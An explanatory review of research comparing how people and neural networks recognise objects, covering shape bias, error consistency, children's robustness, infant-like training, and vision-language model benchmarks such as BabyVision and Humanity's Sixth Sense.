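A network trained on photographs, or on video from a child's head camera, may name objects as accurately as a person but recognise them differently. Adults and modern networks both recognise common objects in nearly all clear photographs, so researchers look for differences using unusual images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin or a photograph with a third of its pixels turned black or white.

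### A cat with elephant skin

Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2019. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different categories. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin nearly always answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet more often classified the image as an elephant.

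The usual score for this test is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network sees 100 of these images and names the shape in 45, the texture in 15 and something else in 40. Its shape bias is 45/60, or 75%. The 40 other answers don't count, so a network could score highly by recognising a few shapes and giving unrelated answers the rest of the time. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the average human shape bias as 96%.

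The test images don't separate shape from texture cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the "texture" keeps its colour and some pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of the same problem. If the curve of an elephant's ear survives the repainting, a network that answers "elephant" may be responding partly to shape. People also answered by choosing among small icons, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. The test therefore probably exaggerates the difference between people and networks. However, some early networks scored below 10%, and these faults seem too small to explain a gap that wide.

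### Counting shared mistakes

Researchers also measure robustness, which is how accurately an observer recognises objects in distorted pictures. But two observers could each get 80% of the pictures right and fail on completely different ones. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is

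κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 images right, and their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Suppose that they actually share 10 of their 20 errors. Then both are wrong on 10 images and both right on 70, so the observed agreement is 0.80 and

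κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If they shared only four errors, κ would be 0, and if they shared all 20, it would be 1. The score doesn't depend on what the errors were, so a person who mistakes a bear for a dog and a network that mistakes the same bear for an oven still count as agreeing.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) shows how to interpret κ when two observers are equally accurate. For an equally accurate network and person, a κ of 0.375 is what we would get if the network copied whether the person was right or wrong on 37.5% of the images and responded independently on the rest.

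When the accuracies differ, κ is harder to interpret. If the person gets 70% right and the network 95%, the expected agreement is again 0.68. Even if the person also misses every image the network misses, they agree on only 75% of the images, so κ can't exceed 0.22. If the network makes no errors, κ is 0. A low score may therefore mean only that a network is much better at the task than people.

### What larger datasets changed

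In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on one kind of distortion helped with that kind but not with others. In 2021 they compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered images and found that networks trained on far larger datasets had closed most of the gap in accuracy. A gap in error consistency remained, meaning that people's errors still overlapped more with other people's than with any network's.

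Klein and colleagues later reanalysed the 2021 results to measure how much they could vary by chance. The difference between people and networks remained clear, but most of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. With 400 images, the uncertainty interval for a single value of κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference the 2021 study found between people and networks. In Brain-Score, a popular ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency.

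Some later networks also rely on shape. Wolff and colleagues report these results, where accuracy refers to the distorted and altered images:

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on captioned web images | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

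By 2026, some networks had matched or passed people on shape bias and accuracy, but not on error consistency. The same is true for a newer set of distortions made for networks trained on web-scale collections. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 on this set, but it has only one person's answer for each image, so it can't show how well people agree with each other.

The highest possible score on the older test is about 0.67, well above the human average, because each person makes some careless mistakes that nobody else makes. A machine that failed only where most people fail would therefore agree with each person more than people agree with each other.

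Some models may already make errors much like people's when grouping the elements of a picture. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested people and models on this task. The strongest general-purpose models had an error consistency of 0.54 to 0.59 with a panel of ten people, compared with an average of 0.489 between two people. The most typical person scored 0.616 against the panel, so these models were within the human range. Grouping is a different task from recognising objects, but the result shows that a gap in error consistency isn't inevitable.

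### Children from four to fifteen

Networks became better at recognising distorted pictures as their training sets grew from about a million images to billions. If people acquire this ability in the same way, young children should have much more trouble with distorted pictures than adults do. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022).

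The children saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then pointed to one of 16 icons. The researchers presented the test as a game to keep them interested. Some children saw pictures in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white, and others saw pictures with a smeared distortion.

Children aged 4 to 6 were less accurate than adults even on clear pictures, but as distortion increased, their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as adults' did. They also did better on distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet. Much of the gap between children and adults came from a few categories. For example, children recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults with cars and aeroplanes. So the children seem to have known fewer categories rather than seen the pictures less well.

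Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen. By the age of five, a child has been awake for about 99.4 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations a second, which gives

99.4 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million fixations

Many fixations show almost the same thing, so the researchers considered 10.6 million to 85 million images a more realistic count. The total number of fixations for 13- to 15-year-olds was 779 million. The network closest to that group in robustness had processed about nine times that number of images during training (7.2 billion, counting repeats).

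Children compare less favourably with networks if repeated images aren't counted. One network trained on 14 million different photographs was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, and that number is close to the lower estimate of how many images a child of that age has seen. But the network was trained on each photograph 30 times, and it is unclear how to count a child's repeated views of the same kitchen.

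The early age at which children become robust is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the estimate. Robustness hardly improved after the age of nine, although the children went on to see hundreds of millions more images. Few can have had much practice with photographs covered in black and white dots. Huber and colleagues conclude that human robustness is unlikely to come simply from accumulating experience with distorted images. They suggest that children may have better inductive biases or richer data, or may generate extra training examples while dreaming.

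The study can't show how much of this robustness is innate, because it included no child under four. A five-year-old has already been awake for more than 27,000 hours, and children may learn most of what they need in their first few years.

The youngest children also used much the same cues as adults. Their shape bias was 88%, compared with 97% for adults and less than 60% for each of the five networks in the study. On distorted pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. Children tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults.

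### Starting with blurred, faint and colourless pictures

Perhaps children learn differently because their eyesight starts out poor. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that early blur helps people learn to recognise faces. Several groups have since trained networks on an infant-like sequence of pictures to see whether this makes them recognise objects more as people do.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that improved in line with measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. The early pictures were blurred and had little colour. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, the researchers also split each picture into patterns of coarser and finer stripes and removed the faintest patterns, removing fewer as the simulated child got older.

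On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the infant-like sequence raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. Another raised the shape bias to 0.83, but its accuracy was about four percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The highest shape bias of any version was 0.90. On badly degraded pictures, networks trained with the infant-like sequence were often twice as accurate as ordinary ones.

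Changing contrast sensitivity contributed more to shape bias than changing blur. In one comparison, the full sequence gave a shape bias of 0.85, while changing contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73 and changing blur alone gave 0.41. Lu and colleagues think that the strongest patterns in a picture mostly carry the outlines of objects, and the faint ones mostly texture. This result gives limited support to Vogelsang's proposal, at least as an explanation of shape bias.

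Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested a related sequence without labels in the main training. Their networks saw videos of objects that went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp, and learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly. The researchers scored errors on damaged pictures as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a 2012 network, so lower is better. With the colour sequence alone, the score was 84.8%. It was 87.3% when they shuffled the stages, 90.8% with full colour throughout and 94.1% when the pictures lost their colour over time.

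The reversed sequence is a weak control because it ended with nearly grey pictures and the test was in colour. Shuffling the stages is a better control. Cai and colleagues trained networks on head-camera video from one child, with an infant-like sequence first and ordinary training afterwards. One type of network recognised 63.0% of the objects in the child's surroundings, compared with 56.3% when the stages were shuffled and 54.9% with ordinary training alone.

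Cai and colleagues call the shape biases produced by their infant-like training sequence "human-like", but the scores were only 19% to 45%, compared with 19% to 41% after ordinary training. They tested just three categories and used their own version of the measure. On plain silhouettes, the infant-like sequence helped one of the four types of network, made no difference to two and made the other worse. Depth perception emerged in the networks during training, and Cai and colleagues suggest that it therefore isn't innate, but infants could still have inherited it.

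The order of training may matter less for blur. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) started with blurred pictures and sharpened them over the first fifth of training. Errors on damaged pictures fell from 24.6% to 17.6%. But when they blurred a random fifth of the pictures throughout training, errors fell almost as far, to 18.0%, and the network did slightly better on clear pictures. The infant-like sequence also kept returning to earlier levels of blur. A version that switched to sharp pictures in one step and never went back had a 23.5% error rate on damaged pictures and made many more errors on clear ones.

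In an earlier study, Alessandro Achille and colleagues (2018) found that blur early in training causes a lasting loss of accuracy in networks, which they compared to the critical periods of animals. Raj and colleagues saw a small loss of accuracy on clear pictures but considered it worth accepting for the gain in robustness.

If poor early eyesight helps children as it seems to help these networks, the benefit would depend on both experience and inheritance. Children learn from what they see, but a largely inherited programme of growth determines how sharply and in what colours they see.

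### Giving networks human eyesight

Comparisons of people and networks can mislead if the two don't take the same test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone distinguished what a system does on a test from what it can do. Someone without their glasses may fail to read a letter chart but still know the alphabet. Firestone recommended giving machines some human limits, or people some machine limits, before concluding that they work differently.

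Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks confidently label them as objects. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's answer, choosing from a few labels as a network has to. People usually picked the machine's label, so the patterns were less meaningless to them than they had seemed.

In the standard test, people see each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to see fine detail well, whereas a network receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues therefore blurred the pictures slightly before giving them to OpenCLIP, which they did not retrain. Its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 and its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. The best earlier network, Imagen, had scored 0.31 on error consistency, so the blurring halved the remaining gap to the human average of 0.43.

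Low resolution is enough to explain Imagen's advantage in error consistency. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's pictures in the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, above Imagen's, even though OpenCLIP can't generate images. This weakens the case for a suggestion Priyank Jaini and colleagues made in 2023, that Imagen made human-like errors because it had learned to generate images. Their suggestion had hinted that people might also recognise objects by using a model of how scenes produce images.

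Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's, and κ tends to be higher when accuracies match. This may explain some of the gain but probably not all, since Imagen was about as accurate as people and its κ was only 0.31. The researchers could also have picked an amount of blur that happened to suit this test. To check, they used a filter based on 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which gave almost the same κ, 0.365.

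The blurred network is good evidence that earlier comparisons exaggerated the difference between people and networks. It also complicates the case for infant-like training, because changing a network's input after training can give it a human level of shape bias. Networks that other researchers trained on blurred pictures had error consistencies below 0.2. Wolff and colleagues suggest that such training may make a network too good at recognising blurred pictures, which changes the errors it makes. They did not test longer viewing times, which let people see more detail and move their eyes.

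### Do benchmarks test mechanisms?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised the many benchmarks that score a network by how well it predicts people's answers or brain activity for a large set of images. In ordinary photographs, elephant shapes nearly always come with elephant skin, so a network that uses only texture could predict the responses of a person who uses only shape. Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should instead change one feature at a time to test a particular hypothesis about how vision works. They wrote that in psychologists' experiments of this kind, networks had often failed to behave like people, for example in responding to the relations between an object's parts.

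The test with elephant skin changes features separately, but a high score on it can still mislead. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a larger shape, which people recognise easily. A network trained on style-transferred pictures, one way to get a high shape bias, found the hidden shape only 14% of the time. Their own best network managed 36%, compared with 9% for an ordinary network. Both kinds of training produce networks that prefer shape to texture in one set of images but lack the human ability to see the shape of a whole scene.

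The journal that published the paper by Bowers and colleagues also printed many replies. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks doesn't count against the approach. This is reasonable, but it also means that one network's success doesn't confirm the approach. James DiCarlo and colleagues, who are involved in Brain-Score, objected that the critics had offered no better model that could take any image as input. They wanted to add more comparisons with people to shared benchmarks instead of building a separate model for each experimental finding.

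Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre agreed with much of the criticism and said the problem was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Some later evidence fits this. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with recordings from monkeys' brains, using a measure based on how strongly each system favours one category over another for each image. Networks trained on richer datasets matched the monkeys less well.

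The work on Imagen supports both sides. A benchmark revealed that Imagen's errors were unusually human-like, but researchers attributed them to the wrong cause. Wolff and colleagues found a better explanation by changing only the resolution of the pictures and measuring the effect on the same benchmark.

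## How vision-language models fare on tasks young children solve

The classifiers that Geirhos and his colleagues tested could only pick a category from a list. A vision-language model answers in words, so researchers can give it puzzles from a children's activity book and compare its score with a child's. But what its language network learned from text also affects its answers, and can override what the picture shows.

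### The fifth leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures, but on the altered animals they were right only 2% of the time. Across seven kinds of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched what a person would expect without looking closely.

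People rely on priors too, but a prior should count for less when the image is clear, as in the Bayesian account of apparent speed. Vo and colleagues found that people could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds, so the pictures were clear enough that a prior should have counted for less.

The models' image networks may have registered the extra leg without their language networks using it. When the researchers trained a simple readout on the activity of image networks, it gave the right number of legs 95% of the time. They presumably did this with other models, because companies don't release the weights of the five above, so the result may not carry over.

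Other results also suggest that expectation caused many of the errors. Removing the background, which made the subject less recognisable, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes, made the models slightly worse. Telling them to rely only on the image hardly helped.

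But facts learned from text can't explain all the errors. Vo and colleagues also invented grids in which the number of dots or tally marks rose steadily toward the centre, except in one altered cell. No model could have read about these grids, yet the five models counted the marks in the altered cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong counts fitted the surrounding pattern. Even on images without backgrounds, roughly a quarter of the answers across the whole benchmark were neither correct nor the expected ones, so the models were probably also bad at counting.

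### Illusions in pictures that contain none

In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed models pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick, such as circles that really differ in size or lines that really are crooked. Many models treated these pictures as illusions anyway. Vo and colleagues found the same weakness when they altered six classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong. The models answered correctly for only 24% of the altered versions, even though the questions needed only a yes or no.

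More recent models do better, at least when the question is about physical facts. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions, with extended reasoning on and off. On questions such as which of two lines is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without.

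When the question was how the picture looks, the illusory answers returned. They made up 71% to 89% of answers even after the prompt had stated the truth. This resembles the way the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in people who have measured the lines. A model might just have a habit of answering "top", however, so Watanabe also calculated

D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

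over pairs of pictures in which the illusion favoured opposite sides. A model that always says "top" scores 0.5. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning averaged 0.85, and it scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer illusion. But a few illusions that affect people, such as the tendency to see a vertical line as longer than a horizontal one, had no consistent effect on it.

The models also reported some effects that the pictures could not have produced. In one control, the discs of the Kanizsa triangle faced outward, so people no longer see a triangle, but the models still reported one in at least 90% of answers. They probably recognised the well-known figure and gave the usual answer for it. Watanabe concludes that even the more convincing results could come from having learned how people describe such pictures. So much of a model's training text describes how things look to people that asking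 it how something looks is a poor way to find out how it processes the image.

### BabyVision

In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues published *Baby Vision*, a widely discussed comparison with children. Its test, called BabyVision, has 388 visual questions of 22 types, including matching an object to its shadow, following a line through a tangle, and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. The researchers took the types from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then looked for similar pictures online.

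Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. On the block-counting questions, where the adults scored 100%, no model scored above 20.5%.

The comparison with children was much smaller. Eighty children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered only 20 of the questions in a 45-minute class. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the paper's chart shows three-year-olds scoring about 40%, six-year-olds 65% and twelve-year-olds 88%, with Gemini at about 45%.

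On a test of 20 questions, each question is worth five percentage points, so Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds was about one question. The score of a model that would get 45% of such questions right in the long run has a standard deviation of

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, so it could easily score 35% or 55% on another 20. Gemini's rank relative to three-year-olds is therefore uncertain, although the gap between most models and the older children is probably real.

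Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds can solve these tasks "effortlessly", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 40%. No babies took the test, and some questions involve metro maps or folding a flat shape into a cube. BabyVision measures skill at puzzles that children gradually master, rather than the abilities of infants.

### Putting pictures into words

Chen and colleagues blame many of the models' failures on turning images into language. In one puzzle, three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three recycling bins. Gemini described each route in words, such as left, then down, then along the bottom, and swapped two of the bins. A person can follow each line by eye. In another puzzle, Gemini described the pieces that might fill a gap as having a "shoulder" or a "narrow neck", which was too vague to identify the right one.

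If words are the main problem, models that draw their answers might do better. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions for three image generators, which had to circle the odd one out or trace a path on the picture. The best generator scored 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and a model may find the path through a maze but be unable to draw it accurately. But the results give little support to the explanation that words are the main problem, so the evidence for it is mainly the reasoning that models wrote out, which may not show how they reached their answers.

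### From 29% to 86%

BabyVision scores rose quickly. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights. The model card published with it gives a score of 65.7%, up from 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size. When Qwen3.8-27B could write and run code, it scored 85.6%, less than nine points below the adults' score.

The model card doesn't explain the improvement. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, the model's score rose only from 84.1% to 85.9%. On ERQA, which tests the visual reasoning a robot needs, it rose from 62.5% to 65.5%. Much better vision in general would probably have raised both scores further, although the first may be near its ceiling. The model more likely became better at this kind of puzzle, perhaps by training on similar ones. Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 extra questions to study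 the effects of such training. However, the model's score for operating a computer from what is on the screen also rose by 20 points, so its progress wasn't limited to puzzles.

A test of general visual ability becomes less informative when one participant has practised its particular puzzles far more than another. The scores are still meaningful, and a six-year-old who has worked through many activity books also has an advantage over one who hasn't.

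Qwen3.8-27B more than doubled its predecessor's score even without running code, and it has neither a body nor anything like a childhood. The improvement also weakens the argument that a machine needs one of these to solve such puzzles, which the low scores in January could have been taken to support.

### Giving children and models the same tasks

Standard tests from child psychology allow a more careful comparison. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The six tasks covered vocabulary, understanding sentences, maths, completing patterns, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and mental rotation. In the mental rotation task, a child sees a shape and has to choose between a rotated copy of it and its mirror image.

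The children didn't all see the same questions, because the software chose harder or easier ones depending on how they were doing. To put everyone on one scale, the researchers used a model whose simplest form is

chance of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the child's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The full version also allows for guessing. Tan and colleagues could then estimate how each child would have done on questions that child never saw.

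The larger models did well on language and maths but poorly on completing patterns. On mental rotation, every model, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Children and models also tended to find different questions hard. In maths, for example, children had difficulty with fractions, while models had the most trouble counting things in a picture.

Tan and colleagues went on to compare wrong answers. For each question, they measured the mismatch between the children's choices and a model's by adding up

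children's share × ln(children's share / model's share)

over the possible answers. Suppose that 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose a tempting wrong one, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model with the same pattern has a mismatch of 0. A model that is also right 60% of the time but divides its errors equally has a mismatch of about 0.15. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first is tempted by what tempts children.

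In maths, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the smallest models made errors most like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' errors were closer to those of more able children. This trend didn't appear in vocabulary or pattern completion. Mismatches between models and children were low for mental rotation, but perhaps only because the models were mostly guessing between two answers.

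Scores also depended on how the researchers phrased the instructions. A small Qwen model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84%. Telling it to reason step by step raised its maths score from 30% to 57% but lowered its vocabulary score from 72% to 48%. Tan and colleagues used one short prompt for all the main comparisons, which makes the models easier to compare but may underestimate some of them. The test questions are publicly available, so some models may have been trained on them.

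### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Some of the largest remaining gaps concern what a picture implies but doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars or why someone stops running after a bus. The model answers in its own words, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement on a list.

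Twenty people scored 93.1% on the test. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Most of the models scored below 40%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% without the pictures and clips, so its score clearly depended on them. No children took the test, although a child could probably answer some of the questions.

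The human score partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 3,466 and kept 15%, dropping any on which reviewers disagreed about the answer. This is sensible, since a question needs a correct answer, but it also removes questions that people would find hard. The filtering doesn't explain why models get so many of the remaining questions wrong.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as mistaking an object or misjudging its size, and 41% to a failure to infer something out of sight, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right. Weak vision therefore seems to be a large part of this gap, even though the researchers excluded questions that could be answered just by seeing the image more clearly.

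Models have difficulty with video partly because they receive too few frames. GPT-6 Astra scored 18 points higher when given up to 500 frames from each clip than when given 10. People watching the same clip see continuous motion, so comparing them with a model that gets only a few still frames would be unfair.

### What tools change

Some software lets a model crop, enlarge and measure an image, much as people lean closer to see a small detail or follow a line with a finger. Guo and colleagues tested two such programs on about three-quarters of their questions. With Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 took a median of 72 steps per question, and its score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. GPT-6 Astra with Codex scored highest, at 59.3%.

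The tools reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Across four combinations of model and program, errors from missing an important detail fell from 154 to 110, but errors from treating things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in depth fell only from 102 to 101. This is the inverse problem again, because enlarging a flat image adds no information about depth.

A model also has to use its tools well. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus scored about the same on BabyVision without code, but running code added 20 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score and less than six to Qwen3.7-Plus's. In the study by Vo and colleagues, access to tools raised o4-mini's score by only two points, because it usually answered without using them.

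Looking more often doesn't always help, either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often. For one question, the models had to estimate the weight of a faint protein spot in a laboratory image from a scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly after enlarging the image once, while Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times and got the answer wrong, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the spot.

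Whether a comparison should allow tools depends on its purpose. A machine meant to read scientific images should be tested with every tool it will have. Researchers testing how well its image network represents a line should be more cautious about allowing tools, because a short program can trace the line pixel by pixel instead.

### A tie on floor plans

On at least one test of spatial understanding, a model has matched the human score. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model receives about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan. It repeats this for 50 apartments and keeps notes as it goes. On a scale where 0 is a random plan and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human participants both scored 0.586. GPT-6 Astra, the top-scoring model on the test by Guo and colleagues, scored 0.497 on this one.

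Half of the raw score depends on which rooms the plan connects, calculated as

connections in both the plan and the apartment / connections in either

If an apartment has five connections between rooms and the plan also shows five, four of them correct, this part of the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The rest comes mainly from the number of rooms and doors and how the doors are distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, the scoring doesn't compare the drawings as images.

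The tie is less informative than it looks. People drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, which may have been easier or harder than the rest, while a model can learn from its notes over all 50. People also scored well below 1, whereas they count a dog's legs almost perfectly. The scoring ignores rotation and reflection, so a plan that is the mirror image of the real apartment loses no points. Models failed to tell shapes from their mirror images in the mental rotation task, so a model could match people on floor plans and still have that weakness.

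### Why an equal score doesn't mean equal sight

A model and a three-year-old could each get eight of the 20 BabyVision questions right but have few correct answers in common. The child might be good at matching shapes, for example, and the model at reading diagrams. Researchers therefore measure error consistency, which is whether the two tend to miss the same questions, as well as accuracy.

Models' abilities can be very uneven. On the full test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83% on one kind of line puzzle but 13% on another that involved connecting lines, while adults scored at least 89% on both. The model's average of about 50% wrongly suggests that it follows lines about half as well as a person. Its score on one kind of puzzle is also a poor basis for predicting its score on the other.

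A child and a model can also fail the same question for different reasons. A three-year-old may not understand the instructions or may lose interest before the end of a 45-minute class, so a low score can underestimate what the child sees. A model may lose a detail when it describes the image in words, or answer with what is usually true instead of what the picture shows.

Assigning an age to a model also gives absurd results. The children's scores come from a smaller set of questions, but if one ignores that difference, Qwen3.8-27B sees like a six-year-old without code and almost like a twelve-year-old with it, while its predecessor sees like a child under three. Yet all of these models can read text and answer university-level science questions that few twelve-year-olds could answer. None of the tests measures whether the models could guide a hand to a cup, as most one-year-olds can.
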